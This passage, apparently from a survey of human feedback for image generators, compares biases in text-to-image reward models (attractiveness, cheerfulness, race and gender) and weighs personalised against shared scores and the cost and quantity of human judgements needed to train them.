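Agreement between raters cannot distinguish settled but differing tastes from careless answers, since two people would agree 52% of the time in both cases. Asking each person the same question again would help, because people with settled tastes would repeat their answers, while careless raters would do so only 52% of the time.

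Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, describe both kinds of disagreement in Pick-a-Pic. When they showed 25 people two fantasy illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat, 18 preferred one and 7 the other. They also reversed 20% of the labels at random to simulate wrong answers, which lowered the average ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Diffusion-DPO from 0.16 to 0.00.

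Their remedy treats error and unusual taste alike. It compares the predictions of several versions of the model saved during training, and gives less weight to pairs where those predictions contradict the label or fluctuate. This protects the model from mistaken labels but can also give the majority's taste more influence. If it halved the weight of every vote for watercolours, the 60–40 split would become 75–25.

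### Attractive faces and cheerful pictures

Some biases start with the raters. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank faces in sets of four. They believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

Of the two real photographs in a set, people tended to give the higher rank to the one whose face they found more attractive. They did this even when asked to judge image fidelity and quality, although the effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. The researchers assumed that the photographs were of comparable quality, but better lighting can also make a face look more attractive, so some of the effect may come from the photography.

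They also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. AI-generated faces with an average attractiveness of 67.9 led real faces averaging 34.1 by about 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, by a smaller margin of 9.8 points, they led by only 12 Elo points.

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes of 100 faces, one at a time. For PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and a fourth preference model, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute. The table combines their results with those from *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether scorers accept deliberately unattractive pictures.

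| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness | Chose the unattractive picture when the prompt asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | Between −0.27 and 0.27 | 91.3% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76.2% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38.1% |

For the second test, Guo and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request things like poor lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. Each scorer took the rewritten caption as its prompt and compared an image made from that caption with one made from the original. A vision-language judge, whose answers agreed well with people's, decided which image followed the rewritten caption better.

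PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from CLIP, so their lower accuracy must come from preference training. HPSv3 started from a different network, so its comparison with CLIP is less direct, but its training data may still explain much of its result. About 89% of its annotators were aged 18 to 40, and the developers dropped pairs that annotators disagreed on. They would probably have dropped a photograph and a watercolour that split annotators 60–40.

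HPSv3 also favours happy faces. When Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry and gave HPSv3 a prompt that asked for anger, it scored the angry version higher in only 19% of cases. The figure was 44% for sadness. BLIP, which had no preference training, was right in 96% of cases for anger and 95% for sadness. About 10,000 real paintings received an average HPSv3 score of 5.86, lower than the scores of most image generators on HPSv3's leaderboard.

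These preferences can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise to raise a reward model's score. They asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the results for HPSv2.1. The average attractiveness score, rated by a classifier from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. Kao and colleagues show a generator trained on HPSv3 adding a person to a picture that should have shown only a chef's hat behind a snowball.

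Mannering and colleagues removed most of the link between scores and attractiveness by adjusting each score according to how attractive a classifier found the face. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction needed just 1,000 images, but it works only for a bias that somebody has already identified and can measure.

### Race, gender and the pretrained network

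Raters can't be responsible for every bias, because the networks have some before preference training begins. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with, for example, images of an Asian female doctor and a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They then used ReNO to raise the score and classified the person's apparent race again.

With HPSv2 as the reward, 89.2% of the images that had shown a non-White person now appeared to show a White one. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Since the change also occurred with CLIP, part of it seems to come from the pretrained network or the image generators. Preference training seems to add to it, since HPSv2 started from CLIP and had a higher figure. Another CLIP network assigned the race labels, so some of them may be wrong.

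Optimising for PickScore made images more sexual. The share that a detector flagged as unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men. PickScore was trained on the choices of app users who wrote their own prompts, and this experiment can't show whether the prompts or the choices caused the increase.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender bias from the comparisons to the reward models. They looked at pairs of images showing a man and a woman doing the same thing. Raters preferred the image of the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPSv2's data, and the image of the woman for 11 of 18 activities in Pick-a-Pic.

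The researchers then scored new images of men and women with prompts that did not specify gender. On average, CLIP scored women 0.07 standard deviations higher, and PickScore scored them 0.12 higher. HPSv2.0 started from CLIP but scored men 0.60 higher, so the shift towards men must come from its training comparisons. That does not prove the raters were biased towards men, since the generators may have drawn the men better.

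The evidence on race is less consistent. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPSv2 ranked White people highest, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest", while Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 slightly disfavoured them. The first team mostly used sets of matched portraits and the second used scenes of everyday activities, so the preference may depend on the kind of picture.

The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests, most of the largest score differences between men and women appeared when the prompt named an occupation. The scorers tended to favour whichever gender holds most of the jobs in that occupation in the United States. The differences were smaller when the pictures showed a uniform or workplace. None of these studies retrained a reward model on different prompts, so they do not show how much bias comes from the prompts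 in the training data.

Even a slight bias in a reward model's scores can greatly change a generator. Cai and colleagues tuned a video generator that showed men about 90% of the time when the prompt gave a person's ethnicity but not their gender. Tuning with HPSv2.0 raised this share to 96%, while tuning with HPSv2.1, which scored women 0.10 standard deviations higher than men, lowered it to 61%.

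### Learning one person's taste

A developer can instead give the generator information about the user. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) requires four comparisons from each person. A vision-language model takes the prompts, the images and the person's choices as input, and the researchers use one of its internal vectors as a user embedding. They add cross-attention layers that feed this embedding into the generator, then train the generator with the Diffusion-DPO loss.

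The same weights can then produce photographs for one user and watercolours for another. A new user needs only an embedding, with no further training.

The tuned model's images beat the original Stable Cascade's in 83% of comparisons for users from the training data and 78% for new users. GPT-4o judged these comparisons after seeing four of the user's earlier choices. In a separate check, it predicted users' real choices with 83% accuracy. The original model had no preference training, so ordinary DPO might have produced some of the gain.

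Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, personalise the reward model and leave the generator unchanged. A shared network scores each image on 50 visual dimensions, and only the weights of these dimensions differ between users:

$$r_u(x,c) = (G + b_u)\cdot s(x,c)$$

Here $s$ contains the 50 scores, $G$ contains the weights that all users share, and $b_u$ contains one user's deviations from those weights. Suppose photographs score 1 point higher than watercolours on a dimension whose shared weight is 0.41. A user whose deviation is −2 has a weight of −1.59 and should choose the watercolour 83% of the time. Training penalises large deviations, so the weights for a user with few recorded choices stay close to the shared ones.

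Bai and colleagues tested individual weights on 631 Pick-a-Pic users. For users with 31 to 60 training comparisons, the model predicted 77.1% of their other choices with individual weights and 69.3% with shared weights. Random clicks can't be predicted from a person's earlier ones, so the difference is evidence that some of the disagreement in Pick-a-Pic reflects lasting taste. However, these users were unusually active, each with at least 11 training comparisons and another 50 for the test.

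The gain was much smaller in a test on people outside the training data. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from recent generators, with 15 people rating each image. Their model takes about 15 rated images from a new user, finds training users with similar taste and blends their embeddings. It also uses details such as age and art experience.

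For 27 new users, the new model correctly predicted which of two images the person had rated higher in 66.3% of cases. HPSv3, which uses no information about the user, was correct in 64.3%. Personalisation may not explain all of this small lead, because the new model had been trained on ratings of the same kind of image and HPSv3 had not.

*Personalized Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a reward model that uses a few of a new user's past choices to infer which qualities that person cares about, then evaluates new images on those qualities. It doesn't require separate training for each user.

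### Minority weights and separate scores

Developers could also keep one reward model but count minority answers more heavily. In the pitcher example, counting each vote for watercolours 1.5 times would eliminate the score gap, and training would leave both styles equally common. A weight of 2 would make watercolours the majority. The developer would have to choose the weight and know which votes reflect a real minority taste, because extra weight would also amplify mistakes.

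Cai and colleagues tried a more drastic version for gender. They trained a reward model on 2.94 million pairs in which the picture of a woman always won, plus some ordinary comparisons. Tuning the video generator with it reduced the share of men from about 90% to 65%. The researchers needed no new raters, but they had to decide which gender the reward model should favor.

If a generator is trained with several scores kept separate, users can choose how to weight them when they request an image. Dang and colleagues trained one generator on three scores: CLIP for the match with the prompt, an aesthetic predictor and HPSv2. During training, an extra input indicated which score the generator should favour. Users could later mix the three by choosing weights, although the model had never trained on mixtures. They did not need to provide any examples.

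The combined model was more flexible, but its aesthetic score of 5.92 was lower than the 6.42 reached by a model trained only for that score. The original model scored 5.33. Separate scores can also contain biases, so someone who turns up the aesthetic score still gets images that the predictor rates highly, which may not match that person's own taste.

### The case for a shared score

A shared score works for people who have never rated anything. Maerten and colleagues' results suggest that, for a new user, 15 ratings may add only about 2 percentage points of accuracy. A shared score also lets developers compare generators on the same scale.

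It is most useful for faults that nearly everyone dislikes, such as unrequested deformed hands. Learning these dislikes separately from each user would waste their answers. Bai and colleagues' formula avoids this by putting common preferences in $G$ and only the differences in $b_u$.

Guo and colleagues consider the argument that defaulting to what pleases most people is practical. They accept that a system may follow general taste by default, but object when it overrides an explicit request. A system can follow such a request without knowing anything about the user. If the prompt asks for an angry face or a badly lit room, a score shared by all users only has to give matching the prompt more weight than general taste. Personal data helps with choices the prompt leaves open, such as whether the cream pitchers should be a photograph or a watercolour.

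## What human judgements cost and how few are enough

Shared and personal reward models both depend on answers that people have to give, one image or one comparison at a time. The price of a usable answer depends on the rater's hourly pay $w$, the seconds $s$ that a judgement takes, the number of people $k$ who judge the same item, and the share $d$ of items that the researchers later discard:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{w\,s\,k}{3600\,(1-d)}$$

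At 16 dollars an hour, a 12-second answer costs about 5 cents. If three people judge every image and the researchers discard a tenth of the images, each usable label costs 18 cents. A thousand usable labels cost about 180 dollars, and a million about 180,000.

### Time, pay and wasted answers

Kim and colleagues, who turned rankings into a soft token for an artist's style, report that raters took 20 to 25 seconds to rank five images. A session lasted 15 to 25 minutes and paid about 5 dollars, slightly above the minimum wage, which works out at 12 to 20 dollars an hour. The 40 rankings for one artist therefore took about 15 minutes and cost 3 to 6 dollars in ranking time. If raters ranked 400 images per artist, the higher of the paper's two figures, the time and cost double.

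The total cost was probably higher. Fifteen people ranked the paintings, and if each did one session, the sessions would have cost 75 dollars and taken about four to six hours in total. The 120 rankings for the three artists account for less than one of those hours. Raters also had to read the instructions and fill in a consent form, and some may have ranked other images in the same session.

Labelling an image for nudity took 10 to 15 seconds, because raters filled in a form with five options that the researchers later reduced to yes or no. Five people gave 650 answers within three hours. Almost a third of these were repeats, which the researchers needed to measure agreement, so the answers covered only 450 different images.

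Asking several people to judge the same pair of images costs more but reduces mistakes. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of nine 98%. Ma and colleagues collected at least nine answers for most of their newly annotated pairs. The same money could instead buy one answer each for nine times as many pairs, which would train the reward model on a wider range of images.

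Some of the rating work produces no usable data. Explicit prompts often produced blurry or unrecognisable images, and Kim and colleagues dropped those that raters labelled "Weird, Low Quality". In the ranking task, raters could tick a box for an unrecognisable image and rank the rest. One such image in a set of five leaves six pairs instead of ten. For *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, three people judged each pair and about half of the pairs were kept, so each pair in the final benchmark required about six judgements.

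Disturbing images can also distress the people who rate them. Kim and colleagues recruited only adults, warned them about harmful images and let them stop at any time. They also planned to release the raters' answers with CLIP vectors of the generated images, but not the images themselves. Their reward model uses only these vectors, so other researchers could train one without anyone having to look at the images again.

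### How much a ranking contains

The 400 pairs from one artist's rankings averaged two to two and a half seconds of work each. This makes ranking look more efficient than it is, because the ten pairs in a ranking of five are not ten independent answers. Seven well-chosen comparisons are always enough to sort five images.

One can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. With 120 possible orders, a ranking of five carries at most

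$$\log_2 120 = 6.9 \text{ bits}$$

A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise comparisons, but it has only 120 possible orders, so it carries at most about 6.9 bits. Forty such rankings therefore carry at most 276 bits, while 400 independent comparisons could carry 400. The true figure for rankings is lower because raters make mistakes and some orders are more likely than others from the start.

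Ranking still compares well with the nudity form. At 20 to 25 seconds, a ranking provides up to 0.28 to 0.35 bits a second. A yes-or-no label that takes 10 to 15 seconds provides at most 0.07 to 0.10. But yes-or-no questions can be much faster when a glance is enough. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, labelled about 600 images in no more than five minutes, or two a second. They were looking for images with unwanted text, which made up 23.7% of the total. If a share $p$ of images is bad, the average label carries

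$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A binary label with $p=0.237$ carries 0.79 bits, so the raters provided about two labels, or 1.6 bits, a second. Ranking is the better use of a rater's time for questions that need thought, such as how strongly a picture resembles Van Gogh's style.

### Three minutes of feedback

Yoon and colleagues needed so few labels because they did not retrain the image model. They trained a small network $r(x)$ to estimate the probability that an image is acceptable, and used its gradient to steer each denoising step:

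$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\omega\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log r(\hat x_0)$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is an estimate of the finished picture, calculated from the half-finished one because the small network cannot score noisy images. The weight $\omega$ sets the strength of the steering. Ideally, the method multiplies the probability of each image by $r(x)^\omega$, but using $\hat x_0$ does not guarantee this.

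Suppose 11.4% of a model's images have a watermark, and the network scores those images 0.1 and the others 0.9. With $\omega=1$, the share of watermarked images falls to 1.4%, and with $\omega=2$ to 0.16%.

In four of the five tasks, most images were acceptable, so the researchers had few bad examples. They trained five networks, each on all the bad images and an equal number of randomly chosen good ones, and multiplied the five outputs. A low score from any one network therefore counted against an image. For pictures of churches, this left 1.36% of images with a watermark, compared with 3.02% for a single network. One network trained on the pooled images did worse, at 3.84%, even though it had five times as many good examples as bad ones. Extra refinement during generation reduced the share to 0.76%.

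| What the researchers wanted to remove | Bad images labelled | Labelling time | Bad images before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9 | 0.42 |
| Watermarks on churches | 30 | About 3 minutes | 11.4 | 0.76 |
| Human faces in pictures of a fish | 30 | At most 3 minutes | 68.6 | 1.0 |
| Bedrooms with visible defects | 100 | About 15 minutes | 12.6 | 1.36 |
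| Unwanted text in "A photo of a human" | 100 | At most 5 minutes | 23.7 | 1.24 |

Only the task with unwanted text used Stable Diffusion. For that task and for the churches and bedrooms, the small network had already learned to recognise objects by training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it only had to learn from the new labels which features were unwanted.

The fish pictures show that the timing of labels also matters. The researchers labelled 10 bad and 10 good images, trained the network, used it to generate new images and labelled again. After three rounds, 2.2% of images still contained a face, compared with 6.8% when they labelled the same number of images from the original model all at once. Labels from later rounds cover the mistakes that the network still makes.

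Such mistakes take more work to find as they become rarer. After the first round, 17.8% of the images were bad, so a person would have to look at about 56 to find ten bad ones. That number rises to about 133 after the second round and about 455 after the third. Going from a low failure rate to a very low one can therefore take more work than all the earlier progress.

Testing also took far more labels than training. For the churches, the researchers compared four versions of the method, using 2,500 images for each. At one label a second, these 10,000 labels would take almost three hours, compared with three minutes of labelling for training. The researchers did the labelling themselves, mostly with criteria that left little room for disagreement. The method only suppresses bad images, so it cannot help if the model never generates a good one.

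### From good and bad to a scale

*HERO* changes the model's weights and still uses only hundreds or about a thousand judgements. In each round, a person looks at 64 or 128 new images, marks the good ones and picks the best. A small network then learns to turn each image into a vector $E(x)$, so that good images end up closer to the best one than bad images do. The reward is the cosine similarity to the best image:

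$$r(x)=\frac{E(x)\cdot E(x_{\text{best}})}{\lVert E(x)\rVert\,\lVert E(x_{\text{best}})\rVert}$$

A good image that barely passed can now receive a lower reward than one that was nearly the best, even though the person gave both the same label. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, uses these rewards to adjust the generator. The next round starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good images, and half of the new images are based on the best one.

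The table gives the percentage of successful images. DreamBooth fine-tunes the model on a few example pictures, in this case four that a person selected. The PickScore column shows the results of DDPO with PickScore as the reward.

| Task | Judgements for HERO | Original model | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DreamBooth | PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal hand | 1,152 | 11.9 | 7.5 | 28 | – | 34.2 |
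| One blue rose in a vase | 512 | 35.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 71.0 | 80.7 |
| A black cat inside a box | 512 | 42.2 | 36.5 | 45.3 | 55.5 | 75.0 |
| A narcissus and its reflection | 512 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 91.2 |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 512 | 41.2 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 99.5 |

D3PO, which also collects new judgements in every round, needed about 5,000 of them to reach a 33.3% rate of normal hands. On the narcissus task, HERO succeeded 78% of the time when good images earned 1 and bad ones 0, and 91% when it converted the same labels into continuous rewards. Learning on the cat task was much slower when every round started from random noise.

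PickScore was trained on more than half a million comparisons, and the model trained with it went through 50 rounds, compared with 8 for HERO. That model still did worse than HERO on every task where both were tested. On the mountain task it did worse than even the original model, perhaps because people usually prefer landscapes without a window frame. A few hundred judgements about the specific task can be more useful than a large collection of general preferences.

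But feedback was hardly worth collecting for some of the tasks compared. Rewriting the prompt, which required no raters, succeeded 93.8% of the time on the mountains task. DreamBooth, using just four chosen pictures, also succeeded more than 90% of the time on the narcissus task with some other prompt wordings. The evaluation for the four 512-judgement tasks was also small. Three people each trained a model and then judged 64 of its images, so they were grading the results of their own feedback.

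HERO trains on one prompt at a time, but what it learns can carry over to other prompts. After training on images for the prompt "sexy", the model produced safe images in 87.0% of attempts on 14 other risky prompts, up from 57.5%. This could spare raters from looking at images for every such prompt.

When raters give feedback in rounds, they may have to wait while the model trains, and the number of labels does not reflect that time. On the hand task, one round of training on all 20 denoising steps took about 10 minutes, or almost an hour and a half over nine rounds. Training on only the last five steps cut the total to about 22 minutes and still worked reasonably well.

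### Asking where the reward model is uncertain

A developer can also save judgements by choosing which images people see. If the reward model already knows that an image is bad, asking a person about it adds little. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, therefore look for images that might be very good but whose score is uncertain. In each round, they train a reward model $\hat r$ on the answers so far and add a bonus $u$ that is larger where the prediction is less certain. They then tune the generator without asking for any new answers. The ideal generator for round $i$ is

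$$p_i(x)\propto p_{i-1}(x)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\;e^{\frac{\hat r(x)+u(x)}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The two powers keep this generator close to the previous one and to the reference model, so that favouring uncertainty does not lead it to produce unrecognisable images. The raters then judge new images from this generator.

Suppose the reward model predicts 6.0 for a studio portrait, with a bonus of 0.2, and 5.8 for an unusual night scene, with a bonus of 0.9. The portrait has the higher prediction, but the night scene has the higher total, at 6.7 compared with 6.2. If people turn out to dislike night scenes, their answers lower both the prediction and the bonus for such scenes, and later rounds use other kinds of images.

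One version of the method calculates the bonus from the image's features $\phi$, taken from the last layer of a network:

$$u(x)=C\,\min\!\Big(1,\sqrt{\phi(x)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)}\Big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over all the images already scored, so the bonus is small for images that resemble them. Another version trains several reward models on random resamples of the answers and uses the highest prediction.

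The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15,360 scored images, collected over four rounds. The average score, on a scale from 1 to 10, reached 8.17 with the feature-based bonus and 7.77 with the resampling version. Collecting all the judgements at the start gave an average of 7.22. Collecting them in rounds without the bonus or the link to the previous generator gave 6.24, so working in rounds was not enough on its own.

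The scores in this experiment came from a widely used aesthetic predictor, not from people. Unlike a human rater, it always gives the same image the same score. If a person took 10 to 15 seconds per judgement, 15,360 judgements would take 43 to 64 hours. Uehara and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the generators from $K$ rounds fall short, on average, of the best possible one. For a linear reward model, this limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

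### Filtering pairs that people have already judged

Yang and colleagues cut the data for DPO much further, to roughly 4,000 pairs, less than 0.5% of the larger Pick-a-Pic collection. Raters preferred the resulting SDXL model 17% more often than one trained on the full collection, and training took about 1% as much computing time.

Their filter, FiFA, gives every pair an importance score:

$$|r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)| + a\,q(c) + g\,\log\lVert c-c_{\text{near}}\rVert$$

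The first term is the difference between the two images' PickScores. The second is a language model's grade $q$ for the prompt, from 0 to 10, which is higher for clear and harmless wording. The third measures the distance between the prompt's vector and a near neighbour's, so unusual prompts score higher. The constants $a$ and $g$ set the balance between the terms. FiFA keeps the highest-scoring pairs, normally no more than five for each prompt.

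The extra terms were added because pairs with a large score difference tended to have worse prompts. Selecting by score difference alone lowered the average prompt grade from 6.81 to 5.71. Adding the grade with a weight of 0.5 raised the average to 7.84. FiFA also more than halved the share of harmful images for neutral prompts, compared with training on all the data.

FiFA chooses the pairs with PickScore, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of human comparisons, so its results do not mean that 4,000 human judgements are enough to improve SDXL. FiFA saves computing time, but only after people have judged the pairs. To save human labour as well, a developer would need to find the informative pairs before asking anyone to judge them.

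Filtering prompts can also improve reinforcement learning. Ban and colleagues tuned one copy of FLUX.2-dev on 100,000 unfiltered Arena prompts and another on 10,000 that a language model had selected for clarity and detail. The copy trained on the selected prompts had a win rate 3.6 percentage points higher. Cutting the selected prompts to 1,000 lowered the win rate from 58.1% to 56.6% when the preference reward was PickScore.

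### From 10,000 votes to 5.6 million

The Arena study provides the best evidence on how many human judgements a reward model needs to cover all kinds of prompts. Ban and colleagues saved their reward model at four points during training and used each version to tune FLUX.2-dev, keeping the faithfulness and constraint rewards the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each tuned model's images with the original model's. Arena's visitors vote while using the site, so the costs in the table are estimates that assume paid raters who take 10 seconds per vote and earn 16 dollars an hour.

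| Votes used to train the reward model | Paid equivalent, dollars | Win rate of the tuned generator, % |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 440 | 53.7 |
| About 100,000 | 4,400 | 60.7 |
| About 500,000 | 22,000 | 61.1 |
| About 5.6 million | 250,000 | 64.2 |

The first tenfold increase in votes added 7 points. A 56-fold increase, from 100,000 to 5.6 million, added 3.5 points. Ban and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but the evidence for the later ones is weak. The 95% interval for the full model runs from 61.7% to 66.6%. If the other intervals are about as wide, the difference between 60.7% and 61.1% is not meaningful, and even the last step could partly be chance. The researchers ran each version only once.

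The experiment may also underestimate how useful a small collection of votes can be. The reward model was trained on each vote once, in batches of about 1,000, so the version with 10,000 votes had been updated only about ten times. Versions with fewer votes therefore also had less training. A developer with just 10,000 votes could train on them several times in smaller batches.

The ranking also depends on the judge. With Gemini as the judge, the older PickScore did slightly worse than the Arena version trained on a similar number of votes, but GPT-5.4 gave the PickScore generator a higher win rate than even the one trained with all 5.6 million Arena votes.

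### When machine labels save money

At the same pay and speed, a human answer costs 4.4 cents. If the answer takes only a one-second glance, it costs 0.44 cents. A machine saves money only if producing and checking its answers costs less than this.

A small project may save little money by using machine labels. In *DeDPO*, Pham and colleagues did almost as well on SDXL when machine labels replaced human ones for 3,750 of their 5,000 pairs. At 4.4 cents per pair, that saves about 165 dollars, before subtracting the cost of the machine labelling.

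It is hard to avoid using machines as judges when the answers are needed during training. In the Arena study, each training step produced 1,152 images, with an average of 18 faithfulness questions for each prompt. This required up to 21,000 answers per step, or about 3 million over 150 steps. One person answering a question every second would need nearly six hours for each step. Even if a lab could afford 3 million human answers, it would spend most of the training run waiting for them.

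A lower price can't always make up for a label's lower accuracy. If both answers are equally likely, a label that is right 70% of the time provides 0.12 bits of information, while one that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53. It would therefore take more than four of the less accurate labels to match one of the more accurate ones. This holds only if the mistakes are independent, and a machine judge tends to make the same mistakes repeatedly.

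### Minutes or millions

A few minutes of feedback are enough when people can recognise a fault at a glance and the model already produces good images some of the time. Watermarks and stray text meet both conditions. Ranking images for an artist's style can also take about 15 minutes, although the evidence that this worked comes mainly from a classifier. Nudity requires more feedback and a written rule for which pictures are acceptable, and Kim and colleagues' labels took up to three hours.

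Changing how a model draws one difficult subject takes hundreds or thousands of judgements. It takes more when success is rare, because most judgements then only confirm that another image has failed. HERO used 1,152 judgements and got a normal hand only about a third of the time. In the wine-glass experiment, people made about 25,600 comparisons to teach a single concept.

General preferences require many more votes because they cover every subject and style, and a fault in one kind of picture is little guide to faults in another. Around 100,000 votes produced most of the measured gain in the Arena study. Millions make sense for a company whose users vote anyway, or one that competes over small differences between good generators, but the evidence does not show that an ordinary project needs that many.

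Small differences are expensive even to measure. To tell a true win rate of $0.5+\delta$ from an even result, the 95% margin of error has to be smaller than $\delta$, which requires about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{0.98}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent votes. A win rate of 60% needs about 100, one of 53% about 1,100, and one of 51% about 9,600.
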